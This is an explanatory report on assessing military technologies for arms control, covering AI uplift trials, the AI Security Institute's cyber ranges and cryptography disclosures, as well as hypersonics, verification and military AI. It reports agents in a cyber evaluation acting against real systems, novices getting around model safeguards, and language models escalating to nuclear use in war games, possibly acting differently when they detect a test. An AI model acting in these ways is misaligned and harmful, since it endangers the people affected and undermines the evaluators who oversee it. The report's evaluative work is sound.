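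The main result rests on four successes against five, which is too few to rule out much. A standard calculation from those counts puts the true ratio of success rates between about 0.2 and 2.8. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer, an outcome that the benchmark scores alone might have led someone to expect. It does not show whether the models doubled a small chance of success, which would matter if the laboratory work is the bottleneck.

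A trial of computer-based tasks had almost the opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

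The most likely explanation for the two results is that AI mostly supplies explicit knowledge, while laboratory work mostly requires tacit knowledge, though the trials also differed in their tasks and in how they scored success. In the screen-based trial, however, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the novices' failures came from using the tool badly. People can learn to use a tool better, and developers can make it easier to use, so a later trial could find more uplift even with the same model.

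Companies also run their own trials, which are usually smaller and faster. Anthropic described one in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, give or take 13 points, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, with the same margin. The ratio is about 2.5, but given those margins it could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6. This uncertainty helps explain why Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. A larger trial would have narrowed the range but delayed the decision about releasing the model.

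### Why a null result expires

A finding of no uplift applies only to the models that the participants used. The laboratory trial was published in 2026 but tested models from mid-2025, which the leading companies had replaced several times by the end of 2026.

A model can change while keeping its name. The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version completed three of ten attempts and the newer version six. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed three of ten attempts on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed. An assessor who had tested the earlier version and recorded "Mythos Preview cannot do this"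 would have been wrong about the newer one.

A finding that a model can do something holds up better over time than a finding that it can't. Once a model has done something, later models from the same company can usually do it too, unless the company blocks it. A failure may come from the model, or from too little time, poor instructions or a badly chosen tool. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a later test, but that the institute noted the model might have solved it with more time or different prompting.

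Part of an old trial remains useful when a new model comes out. The finding that 6.6 per cent of novices finished the laboratory work with only the internet is still evidence of how hard that work is for people. Even this finding will become dated, however, because search engines increasingly put AI-written answers at the top of the page, and researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group that uses the internet without using AI.

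### Simulated operations and the Zero Energy test

In a simulated operation, evaluators give a model tools, a goal and an environment, and let it work out how to reach the goal. For hacking, the environment is a "cyber range", a complete imitation of an organisation's network. Evaluators record whether the model reaches the goal, how far it gets if it doesn't, and the time and cost. The test covers many links in the chain at once, including whether the model can plan, recover from errors and keep going for hours. It doesn't cover how an attacker chooses a real target, how real defenders respond, or what the attacker does with the access.

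In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute then built harder ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak route, so a model had to find a way in that the range's builders had not intended.

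Three OpenAI models tried it:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Many headlines used a shorter time, 5 hours 18 minutes, and a cost of $50, both from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate on this range could be as low as 78 per cent by the usual statistical standard, which is still very high for a network that specialists had tried to make secure. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

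When a range has no planted route, evaluators can't be sure that a way in exists until someone gets in, so a model's failure is hard to interpret. Because the two Astra models got in, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show a real difference between OpenAI's models of July and November, at least with the time and instructions that the institute gave them.

### How the test conditions limit the result

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the evaluators had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. The result is therefore direct evidence of what the models could do for someone who has them without safeguards, such as a thief with a stolen copy, the developer's own staff or a government with special access. A state that trains its own model need not add safeguards, so testing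 without them is the right choice for an arms control assessor concerned about states.

The test removed the model's safeguards, so it doesn't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, since that person would first have to get past them. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and it offers a less restricted version only to approved security specialists, whom it continues to monitor. The test can't show how much these measures reduce the risk.

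Zero Energy's network had automated security controls, but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a good security team time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. The simulation was more realistic for the many small organisations that have no such team.

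The third condition resulted from a setup error, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no passwords or other login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold inside. In the chain of probabilities, the test therefore estimated the chance of success *given* a foothold, with nobody watching. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gains a foothold in one attempt out of five and that defenders stop half of all intruders. A model that always succeeds from a foothold when nobody is watching would then complete one attack in ten. An attacker could afford many attempts at a few hundred dollars each.

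The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. The current result shows that the models can move through a well-built network, but it is much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

Other conditions made the test harder than reality. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer mistakes to exploit. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for reasons like these.

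The lack of internet access shows how safety and realism can conflict in such tests. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls it put in place before resuming most of them around the start of October. Those controls make an accident less likely, but they also make the tests less realistic.

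Zero Energy also had no human comparison group. The five months that some news coverage compared with the model's five hours was the time people spent building the range, not solving it. Uplift can't be calculated from the result without knowing how long a team of professional hackers would need with and without the model. For a novice, the uplift could be huge, since the models needed no help after receiving the goal. For a state with a skilled hacking agency, the main gains might be lower costs and the ability to attack more targets at once.

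OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" danger level is close to what the range measured. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction. The institute's results are evidence of the second ability, though the target was a simulation. They do not cover the first, which concerns many real systems.

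### What defenders have seen in the field

Evidence from real attacks is growing, but it differs from the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were already issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. During safety tests that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

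Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable open models are cheap. So the uplift visible in the field in late 2026 was mostly in scale. The original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy had not yet appeared in the agency's account of real incidents, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only about a week earlier. When the Zero Energy results came out, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus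 for all organisations".

### The cryptography findings

Outsiders can debate the Zero Energy test because the institute published its conditions. On 2 December 2026, the day after those results appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but it gave no details. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack, using quantum computers, against the next generation of encryption. It was unclear whether the warning referred to this research.

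On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain a matter for national security agencies.

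On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies, too, see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

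The finding may matter more to an assessor than any benchmark score, and two governments vouch for it, but nobody outside a small circle can examine it. The British confirmation also has limits. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report how the agency checked it. Whitehouse also spoke of "a discovery" in the singular, while the companies describe separate findings, so Britain may have confirmed all of them or only one.

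Outsiders can look at what the people who know the details have done. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, a change they had planned to make several years from now. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Such changes are expensive, so making them is more persuasive than a statement. Britain's NCSC, however, kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the most important systems. Britain may have judged the danger smaller or thought its deadline already demanding enough. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has the newer protection, according to Whitehouse.

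Anthropic had chosen to publish similar findings a few months earlier, rather than withhold them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that its researchers found with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it let other cryptographers study the work. The December weaknesses, however, are in encryption that people rely on now. The more dangerous a finding is, the stronger the reason to keep it secret, so public evidence will tend to understate what the most advanced models can do.

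Someone who claims to be able to break a cipher can sometimes prove it without revealing the method. A sceptic can make up a test key and ask the claimant to break it, and the answer is often quick to check. The test would still show which cipher is weak, which the companies evidently don't want to reveal, and it would prove little about an attack that only shortens a calculation that would still take too long to finish. But a government that had to convince a rival could use such a test in private. No comparable test exists for a biological weapon short of making something dangerous.

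### Who holds the evidence

AI companies know the most about their own models because they can test unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and can see how customers use the released ones. But they also earn money from these models, choose the tests, set the danger levels and decide what to publish. Companies do sometimes report serious risks despite these interests, as OpenAI did when it rated its own GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. A company's rating is more believable when it commits the company to tighter restrictions than when it loosens them. But a reputation for dangerous power can also attract customers and investors, so even alarming company reports need an outside check.

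| Who tests | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own models, including unreleased versions without safeguards | Low, since it sells what it tests | Complete, including the freedom to say nothing |
| Government institute | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards, if the company agrees | Doesn't depend on sales, but belongs to a government with its own interests | Broad, apart from security secrets and confidential company information |
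| Outside evaluator working with the company | Whatever the agreement allows | Needs the company's goodwill, and sometimes its money | Depends on the agreement |
| Researchers using public models | Released models, usually with safeguards on | High | High, apart from dangerous details |

The AI Security Institute shows what a government body can add. It got a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards, which an ordinary university team could not have gotten, and it published its own setup error along with the results. But its access is voluntary. It had the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and the institute's findings became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The institute has so far run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, so readers can't yet tell how Anthropic's or Google's compare.

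A government institute is also not independent in every way that matters to other states. The institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the British government signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. British intelligence agencies also have an interest in its findings on hacking. A Russian or Chinese diplomat might well accept the institute's figures and still wonder what it had chosen not to publish.

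Outside evaluators can bring specialist skill and a reputation of their own to protect, but the agreement that gives them access to a system can also give its developer a say over what they publish. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. It added that this had not been true of its other published reports. The disclosure allowed readers to take the review into account. Evaluators often publish only a score and a line about having worked with the company, so readers cannot tell what the company could have removed.

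Researchers who buy the same access as the public do not need anyone's permission to publish, and some of the best trials on novices rely only on such access. These researchers can test the tool the public actually gets, but only after its release, and they cannot find out what it would do for an attacker who had removed the safeguards.

For a released model, an assessor can use the company's report for breadth, the institute's test to check the alarming parts, and an independent trial to see what ordinary people can do. For the cryptography findings, there is only a company report and an institute test, and both are partly secret. Britain had an ally who would share the details, but most members of an arms control treaty do not, and would have to decide from a press briefing and a statement of a few paragraphs.

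## Judging effects on peace and security

A weapon's technical performance does not determine whether it changes the risk of war or sets off an arms race. To judge its effect on security, an assessor also has to work out how states would react. That means asking which forces the technology threatens, what their owners would do about it, and how long leaders would have to think in a crisis. Assessors can test little of this in advance, so they rely on a few yardsticks, some physics and arithmetic, and a good deal of expert opinion.

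### Five yardsticks

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A technology can upset it even if neither side builds more missiles. Suppose two states each have 100 nuclear missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is fired at. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys about 80 of its rival's missiles but has none left against the remaining 20, so it gains nothing by going first. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can send two at each silo. This takes 67 missiles and destroys about 96 of the 100 targets, leaving the attacker with 33 missiles against about 4. Each side then has a reason to fire first. A sensor that could find hidden submarines would have a similar effect, because it would also reduce the force that survives a first strike.

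Arms race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build up its forces in response to the other. Missile defence is the classic test case because it looks harmless but can prompt such a build-up. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued that American and Soviet defences could not protect either country from nuclear missiles, and that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, sees the same problem in President Trump's 2025 plan to defend the whole United States. The plan also includes a promise that American missiles will always be able to reach their targets, and Russia and China are likely to want the same for theirs.

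Assessors also ask whether a technology will spread to new actors, including armed groups, and whether armies could use it within the laws of war. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm, take precautions and not cause unnecessary suffering. Finally, assessors ask how the technology would affect existing treaties, for instance by making cheating harder to detect.

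A technology can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) point out in *Negative Multiplicity* that a weapon that makes it easier to obey the laws of war might also make leaders more willing to use force.

Timing within a crisis matters too. In *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) divide an escalating war into five nuclear decisions, from sending a warning signal to launching an all-out attack. For each decision, they consider how combinations of new technologies would affect six factors, including the leader's understanding of events, the time to deliberate and the risk of escalation. They judge that the effect could go either way in all 30 cases. The same combination could encourage restraint early in a war and nuclear use later. They add that politics, morality and emotion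 may outweigh technology. An assessor who calls a technology "destabilising" should therefore be able to say at which decision and for whom it is destabilising.

### Preventive arms control

Preventive arms control means assessing a military technology before deployment and limiting it if it would do serious harm. The method comes largely from German scientists, including the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Götz Neuneck. Some of the early work was for the German parliament's technology assessment office in the 1990s, and five research groups then developed a general framework. As Altmann describes it, an assessment has four steps:

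1. Scientists analyse the technology itself: its properties, how the weapon's effect would travel and what it would do to a target.
2. Analysts work out the likely military uses, including unusual ones, and the possible collateral damage.
3. They check the consequences against a fixed set of criteria. Would the technology undermine arms control treaties or violate the laws of war? Could it serve weapons of mass destruction? Could it destabilise the military situation, speed up an arms race or spread? Would it endanger people, the environment or society?
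4. If the answer is bad on at least one criterion, they design possible limits, work out how to verify them, and decide how far the limits must reach into civilian uses.

Quantum sensors for finding submarines are one of the subjects that Altmann thinks need more study. In the first step of assessing such a sensor, a physicist would calculate how far away it could detect a submarine against the background noise of the sea. If the answer were 100 metres, the assessment could nearly stop there. If it were 50 kilometres, analysts would ask whether aircraft or drones could carry enough sensors to follow a rival's missile submarines. An ability to follow them would matter a great deal in the third step, because those submarines are often the force that makes a first strike pointless. In the fourth step, the assessors might consider keeping such sensors out of agreed patrol areas, and would then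 have to ask how anyone could check this if oceanographers wanted to use the same instrument.

The steps cover the physics before the politics because an assessor who starts from the fear that submarines are vulnerable may never ask about the range.

Several treaties contain preventive elements, including the nuclear test bans, the Outer Space Treaty and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Altmann nevertheless concedes that the wider race for better weapons did not slow down much, during the Cold War or after it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences and moderately limited missiles, but did nothing to prevent missiles with several warheads, which make striking first attractive in the example above.

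If one bad answer is enough to start designing limits, almost any serious military technology will qualify, because almost all of them will do badly on something. The rule identifies candidates but doesn't rank them, and a foreign ministry with six arms control specialists needs a ranking to decide which to work on first.

### The Hamburg survey

Favaro and colleagues, at a peace research institute in Hamburg and funded by the German foreign ministry, tried to make such comparisons systematic. In autumn 2021 they asked 30 experts about twelve military technologies. The experts rated each technology's maturity in the United States, Russia and China on a nine-point scale from basic research to proven use, and forecast its maturity in 2030 and 2040. They then scored its possible effects from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent").

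The full questionnaire had 54 questions per technology. Many came in pairs, one on how much the technology could improve something, such as decision time in a crisis, and the other on how much it could worsen it. The questions on stability concerned only nuclear relations between the United States and its two rivals. "Arms race stability" meant having no incentive to enlarge or improve nuclear forces, and "crisis stability" meant having no incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A third group of questions, on humanitarian principles, covered all states and armed groups.

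The table gives the net result for each technology, after comparing the average positive and negative scores.

| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command and intelligence | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| AI for weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI for information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
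| Quantum technology for making and breaking codes | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Quantum technology for command and intelligence | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Hypersonic weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Lasers and other directed-energy weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Physical enhancement of soldiers | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
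| Mental enhancement of soldiers | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Synthetic biology | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens |

The experts judged anti-satellite weapons to have the worst overall balance of effects. They feared a state that lost its warning satellites in a crisis would assume a nuclear attack was coming. They rated synthetic biology by far the worst for humanitarian principles, because nobody can aim a contagious disease. They rated AI for command and intelligence the most neutral, since better information might prevent a leader from escalating by mistake.

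Favaro and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar scores. It put anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and AI for information warfare together as the group most dangerous in a crisis, though they have almost nothing in common technically. The result supports the idea that negotiators could write limits around an effect, such as blinding an opponent's warning system, instead of around each technology in turn.

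All 30 experts who gave the scores came from Western Europe or North America, and the organisers found them through their own professional networks. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that this probably shaped the answers, since the panel tended to count an American advantage as stabilising and Russia or China catching up as a danger. A panel from Beijing might give some of the scores the opposite sign. This is a serious problem because the survey is meant to inform talks between the United States, Russia and China.

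The sample is also smaller than it looks, because experts had to score only five of the twelve technologies. The survey produced about 8,000 scores, and each expert who rated a technology in full gave it 48, which implies roughly 14 experts per technology. The clustering is even less reliable, because it sorts only twelve technologies on 48 features. A standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, with a maximum of 1, was below 0.5, and one of the five groups contains only synthetic biology.

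Some labels in the table also look odd. For example, it is hard to see how synthetic biology would strengthen crisis stability. Most of the crisis questions were about nuclear command systems, information and decision time, which have little to do with germs, so the label may reflect only a slight difference between two low scores.

The forecasts are also dated, because the experts answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before chatbots based on large language models became widely known. They expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield by 2040, but the organisers suspect that choosing 2040 as the end date encouraged that answer. The experts also agreed more about the future than about the present, which is unusual for a forecast. One likely reason is that they scored technologies they expected to mature near the top of a nine-point scale, where there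 is little room to disagree. Favaro and colleagues cite earlier research in which military forecasts were more accurate for physical technologies than for information technologies, so the four AI entries deserve the least trust.

The survey is best read as a record of what Western specialists feared in 2021, and Favaro and colleagues say much the same. Its questionnaire may stay useful longer than its scores, since another panel could answer it.

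### Hypersonic gliders and the physics

Analysts can check some fears about new weapons by calculation. Officials and journalists have often described hypersonic missiles as faster than any existing missile and "nearly invisible" to early warning systems. If that were true, a country under attack would have much less time to decide how to respond, which would seriously weaken crisis stability.

Tracy and Wright tested both claims with a computer model in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021). In a boost-glide missile, a large rocket carries a glider to the edge of space, and the glider then glides through the upper atmosphere. They based their glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic missile launched on the same rocket.

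The glider's difficulty is drag. It needs lift to stay up, and lift always comes with drag. The model assumes 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag. In level flight at speed *v*, the glider therefore slows at a rate of about

(*g* − *v*²/*r*) / 2.6,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* is the distance to the centre of the Earth. The term *v*²/*r* appears because a very fast object partly "falls around" the planet, as a satellite does, and needs less lift. At 6 kilometres per second the formula gives about 1.6 metres per second lost every second. At 3 kilometres per second it gives about 3.2, so the braking gets worse as the glider slows. In the full model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile spends most of its flight in space, where there is almost no air to slow it.

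Over intercontinental distances, the glider therefore arrives later than a ballistic missile on a low, flat path (a depressed trajectory), but somewhat earlier than one on the usual high arc, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres. Ordinary ballistic missiles already posed the risk of a fast strike before gliders were developed.

Drag also heats the glider, and satellites can detect that heat. Tracy and Wright estimated that the older American warning satellites can detect a source of about 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of how strongly an object radiates in one direction. A glider starting at 6 kilometres per second would stay above that level for 19 minutes, covering about three quarters of its maximum range. With the threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian they used for a newer type of satellite, it would stay visible for essentially the whole glide. After fading from view, it could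 swerve at most 200 kilometres to the side, which would leave the defender unsure about an area roughly the size of Nicaragua.

The main challenge concerned how much infrared radiation the vehicle emits. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, simulated the air flow in detail and found weaker emission than Tracy and Wright had first reported. In a response under the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) called the new data useful but argued that the emission was still strong enough for modern American sensors to detect. They also found large, unexplained differences between the new simulation and an earlier one of the same vehicle. The emission therefore exceeds the detection limit by less than they first reported, but the size of the margin is unsettled. The satellites' sensitivity is secret, so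 both sides have to use public estimates.

The flight times are more reliable than the heat estimates because they come from flight-test data and depend little on the glider's exact shape, which strongly affects the heat. For a glider starting at 6.1 kilometres per second, the model also gave a range of 7,630 kilometres, close to the 7,500 that another analyst had calculated.

Gliders have an advantage in manoeuvring. According to the *HGVS user manual*, the guide to an open flight simulator, a typical long-range ballistic missile follows a largely predictable path, while a glider can turn throughout its glide. But turning slows a glider, and Wright and Tracy found in a later paper that it appears to need high speed throughout its glide to evade current missile defences. Ballistic missiles can also carry warheads that manoeuvre near the end of their flight, and the United States has tested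 several.

The calculation removes one argument that gliders threaten crisis stability, at least for countries with warning satellites. The Hamburg panel also worried that a defender could not tell where a glider was heading or whether it carried a nuclear warhead, and the model does not resolve that ambiguity. Arms race stability depends partly on what governments believe. The American defence budget that Tracy and Wright examined gave hypersonic programmes $3.2 billion, about 3 per cent of its research and development spending. They argue that the organisations building these weapons had an interest in sustaining the exaggerated claims, a sociological argument on which the flight times do not depend.

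### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Finding a technology dangerous is of limited use if states cannot tell whether their rivals are complying with restrictions on it. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined this problem for 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They counted 29 cases because some of the technologies changed character over time.

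They rated each case on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by how the technology looks, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

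| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a treaty (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | States use their own intelligence or restricted inspections (16 cases, including warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections needed but bearable (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no treaties (5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons) |

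Long-range rockets show that a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space centre. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

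Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, while Washington insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to offer a way to prove it. Technology was not the only obstacle, because relations between the superpowers were also poor for much of that time. But they did sign a missile treaty in 1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress, which suggests that poor relations don't fully explain the failure either.

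Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will end up in the dead zone. Its military purpose may be visible only in the code, and armed forces and companies will use similar software for so many things that letting a rival inspect it would be reckless. This prediction is an extrapolation, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. They excluded anything that only improves other weapons.

The two variables give more mixed results when applied to particular uses. Target-selection software on a small drone fits the dead zone well, since the drone looks the same with or without it and both soldiers and farmers fly drones. Very large AI models are trained in huge data centres, which outsiders can find. It is harder to find out what the computers inside are doing, and an inspector who could do so would also learn the company's trade secrets. AI in nuclear command systems has a narrow use, so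 the theory would predict that states could tolerate inspections. But states keep few things more secret than how they would order a nuclear strike. The obstacle to inspection here is the sensitivity of one system, which a measure of how widely states use a technology does not capture.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour, such as what a state may attack, rather than what it may own. Other states can often observe an attack without inspecting any code, but they find out about a violation only after the damage is done.

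### What is known about military AI

The best evidence on military AI concerns how well weapons and targeting systems perform, and it comes from wars in which the warring parties control most of the information. In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that software that steers the drone over the last stretch could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An assessor cannot infer from this large gain in capability whether such drones make another war more likely.

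The evidence from Gaza bears on the laws of war. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. If those figures are right, up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence. Even by the officers' account, commanders decided how little checking was enough and how many civilian deaths to accept. Outsiders cannot say how many people would have died under the same orders without the software.

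Researchers have no comparable field evidence for effects on escalation, so they have put language models into invented crises. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give in. The games had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more careful.

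In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models simulating the same teams. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with details of the scenario. Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run a simulated world of eight countries. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

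These results are a good reason not to let a language model make the decision. They are weaker evidence about a model that advises a general, who can ignore the advice. A model may also choose more dramatic actions when it can detect that it is in a game. The developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the measured rates of escalation are out of date.

Most of the remaining work is reasoned conjecture. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) set out the dangers and benefits of military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They describe "flash wars", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than commanders can step in, though none is on record. They also warn that fear of falling behind could lead armies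 to field AI before testing it properly, and that armed groups could adapt commercial tools. They call the study evidence-based, but it draws largely on UNIDIR's own research and consultations, and it mostly describes what AI "could" or "may" do.

The evidence for some of the technical risks is firmer, because civilian systems have shown similar faults. A model trained on unrepresentative data may mistake a civilian man for a fighter because most fighters in its data were men, or treat a rifle as a threat where civilians commonly carry them. A system that passes its tests in the desert may fail in snow. Testers can look for such errors before deployment, but they can't test whether a rival will panic.

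Persi Paoli and colleagues also take seriously the view that AI could reduce harm. A planning tool could combine a bomb's blast radius with the number of people nearby at different hours, warn that a strike would be unlawful, or suggest another time or method. Better intelligence could also stop a leader from mistaking an exercise for an attack, which is the benefit the Hamburg panel saw in AI for command.

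To test the claim about civilian harm, an army could plan the same past strikes with and without the tool and have lawyers compare the results without knowing which plans used it. That would measure the quality of each decision, but the total harm also depends on the number of strikes. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a strike from a day to an hour, a commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. An army that halves the civilian deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes will kill 50 percent more civilians than before.

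## The chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the few arms control treaties that name someone to carry out assessments of this kind. Its negotiators, who finished the text in Geneva in 1992, provided for a Scientific Advisory Board at the OPCW, which is the closest thing arms control has to a working model.

### How the Board works

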